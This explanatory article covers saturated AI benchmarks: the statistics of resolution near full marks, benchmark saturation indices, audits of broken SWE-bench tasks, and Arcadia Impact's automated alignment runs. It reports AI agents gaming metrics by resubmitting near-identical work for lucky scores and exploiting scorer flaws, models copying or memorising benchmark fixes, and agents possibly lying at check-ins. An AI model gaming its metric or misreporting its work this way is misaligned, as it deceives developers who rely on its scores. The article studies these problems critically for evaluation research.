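# Saturated metrics and how they change the behaviour of AI agents and their developers

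## What does it mean for a metric to be saturated?

A metric is a rule for giving work a numerical score. It is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that better work no longer scores visibly higher. For example, an exam on which half the class gets full marks cannot rank that half. Saturation matters more in artificial intelligence than it used to, because developers now give metrics to agents (AI models that act over many steps, with tools such as a code editor or a web browser) and ask them to raise their scores. An agent with nothing left to gain on its metric still has time, tools and the instruction to improve its score. Some agents in that position have built harder tests for themselves, and some have stopped. Others have resubmitted much the same work until they got a lucky score, or have exploited flaws in the scorer.

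Suppose a developer asks an agent to raise a small language model's score on a mathematics test of 1,000 questions. The metric is the share of questions that the small model answers correctly. The questions and the metric together make a benchmark, a fixed test that people use to compare systems. The agent edits the training data, retrains the model and runs the test. It keeps the change if the score rises, drops it if not, and then tries something else. This process is called hill-climbing. A change can raise the score on these particular questions without making the model better at mathematics, so the developer also keeps a held-out evaluation, a second set of questions that the agent never sees while it works.

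*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (flattering the user). The agents optimised for several public safety benchmarks at once, and the researchers then checked the results on a held-out one. In one run against deception in a small model, Gemma-2-2B, the agent made more than 150 attempts and closed 82% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap. Across the ten behaviours, the figure ranged from 26% to 96%. An agent at 96% has much less room to improve than one at 26%, even though both have the same kind of instruction.

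### Full scores and flat scores

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnant. For example, ten leading models might all score about 40%, and a new kind of model may separate the scores again. The definition leaves out human performance because models can exceed it and still differ measurably from one another. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a benchmark is saturated because few benchmarks have good estimates of their noise or ceiling. The paper's saturation index, which measures how tightly the top models cluster, uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling.

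Headroom is the distance between the current score and the attainable maximum, the highest score that a system can reach by doing the task as intended. Faulty items often make that maximum lower than it looks. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, contains tasks whose tests reject working solutions, according to an OpenAI audit that Akhtar and colleagues cite. If the answer key of the mathematics test is wrong on 30 of the 1,000 questions, the attainable maximum is 97%. A model that scores 96.5% then has 0.5 percentage points of headroom, not 3.5. A score of 99% should worry the developer, because at least some of those marks came from something other than correct mathematics.

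For an agent in the middle of a run, a slightly different distinction matters most, between a score that can't go up and one that the agent can't raise honestly. When the small model gets 1,000 out of 1,000, no further submission can raise the score, even by cheating. When the score is 91% and none of the agent's remaining honest ideas improve it, a lucky rerun still might, and exploiting a flaw in the scorer may add several points. The agent can therefore still act on an instruction to raise the score in the second case.

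Legitimate gains in an agent's score can stop before it reaches full marks for several reasons. The agent may have reached the highest attainable score without knowing it, or it may have reached the limit of its own skill. Its remaining improvements may also be real but smaller than the noise in the score. These cases look alike on a chart of score against time, but the first calls for fixing the answer key, the second for a stronger agent, and the third for a longer test.

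### Why a test loses resolution near the top

*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, treats an evaluation as an experiment in which scoring a fixed set of items against a metric gives a noisy estimate of a quantity that nobody observes directly. How well a test separates two systems depends on how large the gap between their scores is relative to that noise. Near the maximum score, both the gap and the noise shrink, but the gap shrinks faster, so the systems become harder to tell apart.

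Test theory measures ability in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A model that solves an item half the time has odds of one to one, or 0 logits, and a model that solves it 98% of the time has odds of 49 to one, or about 3.9 logits. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies the usual formula to language models. The probability P of a correct answer is an S-shaped (logistic) function of a(θ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply P rises with ability. When a = 1, the slope of this curve with respect to θ is P(1 − P).

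On a test of similar items with pass rate p, a small improvement of d logits raises the score by about p(1 − p)d. An improvement of 0.2 logits, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.22, takes a model from 50% to 55%. The same improvement takes a model from 98% to just under 98.4%, or about four more correct answers in a thousand.

The noise comes from the ordinary statistics of proportions, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for language models. The standard error of a pass rate over n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two systems with similar pass rates it is about √(2p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the gap by this noise gives

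d × √(n · p(1 − p)/2)

which is the number of standard errors by which the better system should lead. With 1,000 items and d = 0.2 it comes out as follows.

| Pass rate | Gain in score (points) | Standard error of the difference (points) | Lead in standard errors | Items needed to match the resolution at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1,600 |
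| 90% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2,800 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 5,300 |
| 98% | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 12,800 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 25,300 |

By convention, a difference is significant at 1.96 standard errors. The improvement that is significant at 50% is not significant at 98%, where the developer would need about 13 times as many questions to detect it equally well. Even a model that halves its failures, from 2% to 1%, leads by only 1.8 standard errors on 1,000 questions. Miller calculates, under assumptions he calls fictional but reasonable, that a test needs roughly 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference four times out of five, but a score of 98% can rise by at most two points.

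The calculation treats all items as equally hard, which no real test satisfies, but the argument carries over item by item. The statistical term is Fisher information, which measures how much one answer reveals about ability, and in this model it equals a²P(1 − P). It peaks where the model has an even chance. As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains, an item that a model will almost surely solve reveals little, an item that it will almost surely fail also reveals little, and the same item can be informative for one model and useless for another. (The same term matters in reinforcement learning, where a task that a model solves on every attempt gives it almost nothing to learn from.)

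Scores can also stagnate in the middle of the range when a test mixes very easy and very hard questions. If 500 of the 1,000 questions are trivial for the model and the other 500 are hopeless, it scores 50%, and so does a slightly better model. The table's first row would indicate good resolution, but the test would have almost none. Something like this happens on real benchmarks. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that the estimated information falls to nearly zero for a large fraction of items, and that this is worst at the two ends of the ability range, among the weakest and the strongest models. Part of the drop comes from treating each item's difficulty as exactly known, and averaging over the uncertainty about difficulty largely avoids it.

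Comparing two systems question by question makes a difference between them easier to detect, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and the comparison removes this shared noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the standard error of a difference on shared items is typically close to √(p(1 − p)/n), about 1.4 times smaller than the unpaired figure. In the example, pairing raises the lead at 98% from 0.63 to 0.89 standard errors. It raises the lead at 50% by the same factor, so the 13-fold penalty does not change.

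Averaging several answers to each question helps further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference between models scoring near 50% is 11 points without these methods and 2 to 4 points with both. But averaging removes only the noise from a model answering the same question differently on different tries, not the noise from which questions are on the test. And if both systems solve every question on every try, their scores are identical and averaging can't separate them.

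Other corrections widen the error bars, because published ones are often too narrow. Questions that share a reading passage are not independent, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the mathematics test, the comfortable lead of 2.2 standard errors at 50% would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.3. A test can therefore stop separating systems well before their scores appear close to the maximum.

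When a metric is saturated, its score no longer shows which model is stronger, but other output from the same test still can. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this using items that the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved. The researchers collected transcripts, which record a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, from newer models that also solved these items. Every answer was correct, so the score gave no information about which model was stronger. A language model then compared the transcripts in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict each newer model's ability on harder items. Across 16 models, the squared error of these predictions was 5.3 times lower than that of assuming each newer model had the average ability of the older models.

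The method is not dependable yet. In mathematics and science, it did no better than that simple assumption in four of the ten periods the researchers tried, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Still, the result suggests that developers may learn a lot more from the mathematics test, even when a model gets everything right, if they examine how it reached its answers.

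### Bounded and unbounded metrics

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so a system that improves for long enough will approach that limit. Unbounded metrics, such as the profit of a simulated business or a program's speed-up over its original version, have no fixed maximum, but real gains on them can still run out. No program finishes in zero time, so there is a limit to the speed-up it can attain, though usually nobody knows what that limit is. An agent close to it, like the agent stuck at 91%, has little room for real improvement, but luck or a faulty timer could still raise its score.

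Converting a bounded score to an unbounded scale does not restore the missing information. If the developer reported the mathematics score in logits, which have no upper limit, the gap between 98% and 99% would look wide, but the uncertainty would grow too. On 1,000 similar items, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.06 logits at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.23 at 98%. The ability scale is useful when the tester can also pick harder items. Hofmann and colleagues chose the most informative items for each model as its training went on. With 50 items per benchmark, the rank correlation between the stage of training and the measured performance was 0.86, compared with 0.62 for a standard method. This works only while the pool still contains items that are hard for the model.

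### How saturation differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Rewarding a higher number rewards anything that raises it, including things that have nothing to do with the quality the number was supposed to track.

A metric can saturate without anyone gaming it. If the 1,000 questions are long additions and the small model learns to add, it will answer them all correctly, and its full score will reflect real ability. Akhtar and colleagues similarly argue that convergence near the ceiling of a valid public benchmark may show real mastery, and that it becomes a problem when the benchmark can no longer distinguish between models. Gaming can also distort a metric that is far from saturated. If an agent slips into the training data the answers to 100 questions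 the model would have missed, the score rises from 40% to 50%. The metric still has plenty of headroom, but it no longer measures mathematical ability.

The two problems occur together when an agent has not reached full marks but can no longer raise its score honestly. The pressure to raise the score is as strong as before, and the only remaining ways to do so don't improve the mathematics.

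## How fast do public benchmarks saturate, and how do developers react?

Leading models' scores on a public benchmark can now rise from very low to nearly perfect in little more than a year. Developers usually then drop the benchmark and report scores on a harder one. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text-based benchmarks, from general-knowledge quizzes to coding tasks for agents, and classed 29 as highly or very highly saturated, though that figure depends a lot on how they calculated it.

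### Counting saturated benchmarks

The researchers read 61 documents in which large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, described new models between January 2022 and November 2025. Of the 190 benchmarks named in these documents, they kept those that were used in at least five documents and had up-to-date public leaderboards. They then added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. For each benchmark, they recorded its age, size, format and authorship, and the scores of the five best models.

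Their saturation index, S, starts from the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error to get R, and convert R into a number between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

S = exp(−R²)

When the five leading models score almost alike, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, at least 0.9 as very high, and 0.01 to 0.3 as low. The researchers set m, the effective size of the test, to the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If they had used the number of questions itself, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated.

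Suppose the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 94% on a test of 400 questions. With an effective size of 20, the standard error of the gap is 6.5 points. R, the gap divided by its standard error, is then 0.46, and S is about 0.81, or high saturation. Using all 400 questions instead, with the same models and answers, reduces the standard error to 1.5 points. The gap is then 2.05 standard errors, which would count as statistically significant, and S is about 0.015, or low saturation.

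The square root partly makes up for the index's strict cut-offs by inflating the standard errors. S reaches 0.7 only when the gap between the best and fifth-best models is below 0.6 standard errors, so with ordinary standard errors, many benchmarks that cannot separate the leading models would be classed as "low". On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%, a difference of five problems. The index is 0.92, which fits common sense. Using all 500 problems instead of the square root of that number would lower it to 0.14, or "low", even though the gap of 1.4 standard errors is not significant.

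Akhtar and colleagues checked how much these choices matter. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same class when they used the full number of questions, and 14 did when they ignored test size altogether. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9. Claims that one benchmark is more saturated than another are therefore fairly safe, but the claim that half of all benchmarks are saturated is much less so.

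The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly to keep its questions out of training data, has an index of 0.99, although the leading models score only about 79% on it. So at least one of the 29 benchmarks is stagnant but not saturated. Stagnation can end, and Akhtar and colleagues give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

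### What predicts saturation

When the researchers considered all the benchmark properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of a high index, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Neither keeping the test questions private nor asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made a visible difference. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

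The finding about size follows partly from the formula. If the scores stay at 97% and 94% while the test grows from 400 questions to 40,000, S falls from 0.81 to 0.12 without any change in the models. There are good statistical reasons to expect larger tests to separate models better, but this finding adds little evidence for that.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is fairly weak. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The link with age is stronger in the joint analysis, but that analysis fits many properties to only 60 benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores converge because developers optimise against the same test for years, but they acknowledge that they cannot establish this from their data. A simpler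 explanation fits equally well, which is that older benchmarks were written to challenge weaker models and are therefore easy for current ones.

The result for private test sets is based on four benchmarks. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold, because four benchmarks picked at random from these 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The study therefore cannot rule out that privacy helps. It does suggest that privacy does not guarantee protection against saturation, because the private benchmarks had much the same indices as the public ones.

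According to the paper's abstract, expert authorship is the only design choice that protects against saturation. Expert-written benchmarks had lower saturation indices than others of similar age, but the main text presents this result cautiously because the groups differed in age overall.

### How long benchmarks last

The histories of individual benchmarks show the speed more directly. In the table below, the figures for MATH-500 and for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, come from Akhtar and colleagues. The figures for Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Those for SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, come from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

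| Benchmark | Released | Best score at first | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | March 2021 | 6.9% | 99.2% by late 2025 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | 87.7% by late 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% in September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3% within eight months |

MATH-500 lasted more than four years, while Epoch declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated after about 14 months. The two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 and reduced their number from 50 to 43. These benchmarks are also famous, and developers may work harder on them than on most others.

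Humanity's Last Exam has already gone longer without saturating than FrontierMath Tier 4. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI say they built the exam because models had passed 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. They included only questions that the leading models of the time could not answer reliably, and released 2,500 of them in January 2025. By May 2026 the best score was 46.4%, according to Scale AI's figures in Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

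Selecting questions that models fail can let through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly confirmed this. In September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, and by November the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 80.2% on it. The difference between 46% and 80% reflects the change of questions as well as better models.

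*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that a benchmark's useful life has shrunk from years to months. It advises benchmark makers to aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, and describes a benchmark as already useless if the best model scores 80% at launch. A low starting score does not guarantee a long life, though a very high one leaves little headroom. FrontierMath Tier 4 started at about 5% and lasted 14 months, whereas GPQA Diamond started at 38.8% and two years later its first- and fifth-ranked models were still almost five points apart.

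### Two replacements for SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Each task comes from a bug that people reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code as it was before the fix. Its own fix must pass hidden tests that check whether the bug is gone and the rest of the code still works.

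Many of these tasks were unfair because some reports were too vague and some tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts that the company had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024, it published 500 that the engineers considered sound as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard entry in model announcements.

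Progress later slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one problem, but the tests checked fixes for three.

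Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best model's score. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. One of them required an edit_only parameter that the description did not ask for. The parameter still appeared in the model's written reasoning, along with roughly the version of the software that introduced it.

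To look for memorised tasks more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. They had therefore been trained on parts of the benchmark, although the test doesn't show how much this raised their scores. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

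Scale AI had launched SWE-bench Pro five months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) cites high scores on Verified as one reason for building the new benchmark, and describes its tasks as more varied, more difficult and based on code that models had not seen. OpenAI's checks found that models had memorised some material from Pro too, but less than from Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

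The best score on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI also audited this benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate group of engineers, with five assigned to each task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Again, many tests were too strict and many descriptions left out requirements. Other descriptions were misleading, and some tests could pass incomplete repairs. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

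The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of all the tasks, which found 15 to 24% of them unsolvable.

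Faults like these are easy to miss while a benchmark is new. When the best model scored 23.3%, it failed 561 of the 731 tasks, and the engineers later considered at least 312 of those sound, so a failure was more likely to come from the model than from a faulty task. As models improve, faulty tasks make up a larger share of the remaining failures, and people start to examine them.

### What a score of 80.3% can mean

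If about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, it seems odd that a model could score 80.3%, which corresponds to passing 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the 249 they counted as broken. By the agents' count, it must have passed at least 56 of 200 broken tasks.

Loose tests explain some of these passes, because they make a broken task easier. The engineers most often chose loose tests as the fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30 tasks). A model that passed every sound task and every task with loose tests would score 75.4% by the engineers' count and 76.7% by the agents' count, so loose tests can't account for the whole score.

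A model may still be able to pass a task with strict tests or a vague description, for example by guessing the expected function name from the project's conventions. To reach 80.3% this way, a model that passed every sound task would also have to pass between 15% and 20% of the remaining broken ones. That pass rate on broken tasks seems plausible, but passing every sound task seems much less so. For each sound task it failed, the model would have to pass one more broken task.

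Memorised or copied solutions would help with both kinds of task. A model that reproduces the original repair will use the names the tests expect, even if the description covers them poorly. There is direct evidence that some models copied solutions on SWE-bench Pro, and direct evidence of memorised repairs on SWE-bench Verified. Neither finding shows how much of the 80.3% came from such solutions.

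The audits may also have counted too many tasks as broken. If 15% of the tasks are broken, the lower end of the independent estimate, a model could legitimately pass up to 85%, and a score of 80.3% would need no explanation. If 24% are broken, the upper end, the model would still have to pass at least 31 unsolvable tasks to reach that score. The audits could also have missed broken tasks, because OpenAI's reviewers examined only those the filter had flagged.

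The most likely explanation is a mix of loose tests, lucky guesses and some memorised or copied fixes. Developers could help distinguish these causes by publishing separate pass rates for sound and broken tasks. If a model did almost as well on tasks that require an arbitrary name as on sound ones, memorisation or copying would be the most likely cause.

Much of the improvement could still be real. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% represents 417 more solved tasks. Even if these included all 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken, the other 168 were sound, which is a rise of 23 points. Some of those 23 points may come from copying, and some from changes in the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) or in the computers that run the tests. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes faults that the centre had to fix in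 the testing software during its first large runs, and documents the centre's hardware because it can affect the results.

### Which benchmarks laboratories report

Laboratories have many benchmarks to choose from, and there is little agreement on which ones matter. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) compared the benchmarks in laboratories' model cards (the documents that accompany a new model), industry indices and papers at leading conferences. It counted 522 benchmarks, of which 454 appeared in only one of the three groups and 3 appeared in all of them. The model cards included 166 of the 522.

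*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected benchmarks that appeared in at least two of five recent release reports, including the reports for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It assumed that developers who independently choose the same benchmark regard it as important evidence. That assumption may be too strong, because developers also have a reason to report the benchmarks their competitors report.

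Saturation seems to influence which benchmarks developers report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that several recent reports had cut back on MMLU and MATH-500 or left them out, and favoured GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the newer versions of ARC-AGI. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for example, have no reported score on either of the older tests. According to the paper, a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons. These omissions make comparison harder for everyone else. The Indian models in the study had their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, but the newest leading models have no published scores on those tests.

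Developers can use the same freedom to hide weak results. According to *GardenBench* (2026), providers can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and omit the others. Saturation is a plausible excuse for dropping a test, since outsiders can't easily tell whether the test had become too easy or the new model did badly on it. A cruder method is to use different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" in this way.

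Researchers who build models for satellite images and other geographical data have no common set of tests. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found that the number of benchmarks used in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. About 35% of the papers used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. As a result, nobody can rank the models across this literature, even though many of the tests may be far from saturated.

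A developer can also keep an old benchmark and make more modest claims about the results. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty in the scores and using larger tests, but *Position* (2026) disagrees about the larger tests. It compared up to 20 leading models on each of ten benchmarks, two models at a time. In one check, it considered a model's lead negligible if the average lead was less than 0.2 times the variation in that lead between the benchmark's datasets. More questions of the same kind would not settle such a comparison, because the winner depends mainly on which datasets the benchmark includes. A larger test can reveal a small but consistent lead, but a lead that changes from one dataset to the next calls for a weaker claim.

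### The performance paradox

Organisations replaced worn-out measures long before AI developers did. Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described this pattern in *The Performance Paradox* (1994). A performance measure is useful to a manager only if it varies. If every branch of a bank reports the same customer satisfaction, the manager can't use the figure to tell which branch needs attention. Yet using a measure tends to reduce its variation. *The running down of performance measures* (Meyer, 2010) argues that people respond to measures in ways that make the measures worse at separating good performance from bad.

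Managers then bring in new measures, which tend to correlate only weakly with the old ones. This makes sense, because a new measure that closely tracked the old one would vary just as little. But each replacement also changes what counts as good performance, and people redirect their efforts accordingly.

ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, lists four reasons why measures lose their value, and each has a counterpart in AI. "Positive learning" means that people get better at the task, as models did at mathematics. "Perverse learning" means that people discover what the measure covers and manipulate it, as models did when they copied repairs from commit histories. "Selection" removes the poor performers, leaving only good, similar ones, which also happens when developers compare only the leading models. "Suppression" hides differences that still exist, as when a developer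 leaves out a weak result.

Changing benchmarks can redirect a laboratory's work because laboratories use the scores to plan. OpenAI says that flawed evaluations can affect its research priorities as well as its safety decisions. When a laboratory replaces a general-knowledge test with a test of software repair, its researchers have a reason to spend more time on programming and less on factual knowledge. Users may want some of that shift. But a skill can get worse after everyone stops measuring it, so an old benchmark can still be worth running as a check even when it can no longer be used to rank the best models.

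The move from SWE-bench Verified to Pro probably redirected less effort, because both benchmarks test software repair. Scale AI found that the same four models led on both but scored considerably lower on Pro, which left more room to measure further progress. Pro also repeated many of Verified's faults. Both benchmarks reuse material that programmers wrote for one another, and tests written to check one particular change often reject other valid solutions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. This should avoid some of these faults, but it costs more and makes comparison with earlier scores harder.

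Replacing measures often may not leave people better informed. Meyer's *Rethinking Performance Measurement* cites surveys in which accountants rated their organisations' performance measures. The share who called them "poor" or "less than adequate" was 35% in 1992 and 33% in 2001, with no clear trend in between, although organisations kept changing their measures. The surveys recorded opinions rather than the quality of the measures, but they give little sign that the new measures were better.

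Public bodies also often face disagreement about what good performance is. For this reason, *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) recommends systems that can handle several contested indicators, with balanced pressure on them. AI regulators also change their tests more slowly than laboratories do. Akhtar and colleagues warn that regulations with a fixed list of benchmarks often can't keep up with saturation. They think the worst case is a saturated benchmark with known faults, because officials may believe its high scores settle a question about a model's abilities.

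## What does an agent do when its score is already at the maximum?

In August 2026, Arcadia Impact, which works on automating AI alignment research (research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), published *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three research runs. In one, the researchers had accidentally chosen a metric that was already saturated, so the agents had full marks almost from the start. The agents wrote harder tests for themselves and worked on passing those.

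### A run with nothing left to score

Each run starts with a task, a description of the metric and four to six agents based on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The agents work for about 16 hours and together produce a couple of hundred submissions. Each submission is a pull request (a proposed change to shared files that others can read and comment on) containing a hypothesis and a result. Arcadia's scaffold scores every submission on a held-out metric and posts the score on a leaderboard. The agents can't see the held-out data, but over a long run the scores can reveal a good deal about what the metric rewards.

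The researchers use a check-in to find out what an agent is working towards. They copy the agent's conversation in the middle of a run and question the copy, which leaves the original undisturbed. They ask it to describe its current goal in its own words, and whether it would behave differently without other agents, a leaderboard or a single winner. Another model then compares the answers and the agent's behaviour with what the researchers wanted, and scores the agent from 0 (working purely for the measurement) to 100 (working purely for the intended outcome).

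Arcadia's researchers warn that an agent can lie at a check-in, though they have found check-ins surprisingly effective. The question about competition is also leading, because an agent can infer from it that someone suspects the leaderboard is distorting its work. The submissions are stronger evidence because they record what the agent did.

In the saturated run, the task was to train a particular behaviour into a language model so that it would survive later fine-tuning, which is further training on other data. The model also had to keep its general abilities. The scorer put each submitted model through a fixed round of fine-tuning and then tested both the behaviour and the abilities. The fine-tuning was evidently too mild, because the score reached its maximum immediately.

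The agents noticed that the metric was saturated and built harder tests, including stronger rounds of fine-tuning that they ran themselves. They used these tests to improve their methods and arrived at a method that the researchers considered correct and useful. The researchers were surprised and repeated the run with one fewer agent and everything else unchanged. The new group also concluded that the metric was saturated, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

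Arcadia's researchers call this by far the most successful of their three runs. In the other two, some agents resubmitted near-identical work in the hope of a lucky score. The researchers say this run succeeded because the agents could not pursue the letter of the task, which was to raise a number, and so were free to pursue its spirit. They add that their best runs are generally those in which the agents don't prioritise hill-climbing.

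### Other explanations for the harder tests

The task itself may have suggested the harder tests. If the aim is to make something survive fine-tuning, an obvious way to make the test harder is to fine-tune for longer or on different data. Robustness researchers do this routinely, and language models are trained on many of their papers. An agent with full marks for summarising a court judgment has no equally obvious way to make its test harder.

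The agents also had many hours left that they had to fill. Arcadia asked for hypotheses and results, and a harder test produces both even when the score doesn't change. Agents that could finish early, or could submit only improvements to a score, might have behaved quite differently.

Full scores also ended the competition between agents. When every agent is at the top of the leaderboard, none can gain a place, and resubmitting work in the hope of a lucky score is pointless. Arcadia's explanation stresses the lack of a score to improve, but the lack of competition may matter as much, and the saturated run removed both at once.

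There is also reason for caution, because the researchers themselves judged how well the run went. In another of the three runs, the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done valuable work and missed that some had gamed the metric. The agents' reports also became harder to follow over time. Late in the saturated run, an agent titled a report with the claim that a result "completes the keying x meta 2x2". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent sabotages it, because many of its tasks are vague and hard to supervise.

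The saturated run's main result is less vulnerable to this problem than most, since other researchers could test whether the method holds up under new rounds of fine-tuning. The claim that this run was the best of the three is weaker, because the runs differed in much more than their headroom. One of the tasks, for example, was to write a blog post for language models to grade.

Agents can also do good research when their scores have plenty of room to rise. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied had such room, and their best methods generalised beyond the benchmarks they optimised. They closed an average of 85% of the safety gap for deception across several runs. Anthropic also asked 28 human safety researchers to devise methods in up to eight hours, and Claude outscored them. Its best method against deception performed 20% better than the best human proposal. The humans couldn't revise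 their proposals after seeing a score, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of having a score to improve.

Finally, there was only one run and one rerun. The original run doesn't really test Arcadia's explanation, because it prompted that explanation. Even if agents in this position built harder tests only one time in five, a single rerun would have a 20% chance of producing that behaviour. The agents within a run don't count as separate cases, because they could read one another's submissions and one agent's idea could have spread to the rest, although Arcadia describes them as turning to harder tests independently.

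The explanations predict different results, so an experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would give the same task different amounts of headroom, chosen at random for each run, by varying only how severe the scorer's fine-tuning is. With mild fine-tuning, any reasonable submission would get full marks, and with severe fine-tuning, early submissions might get 40%. To compare the runs fairly, the researchers would test each final method on further rounds of fine-tuning that no agent had been scored on. People who didn't know which runs were saturated would read the submissions. It would also help to let some groups finish early and to hide the leaderboard from others.

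| Explanation | What the experiment should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| The agents had no number to raise | Saturated runs produce more home-made tests and better final methods |
| The task suggests harder tests | Home-made tests are about as common in runs with headroom |
| The agents had time to fill | Agents that may finish early stop soon after reaching full marks |
| The competition had ended | Agents with headroom but no leaderboard behave much like those in saturated runs |

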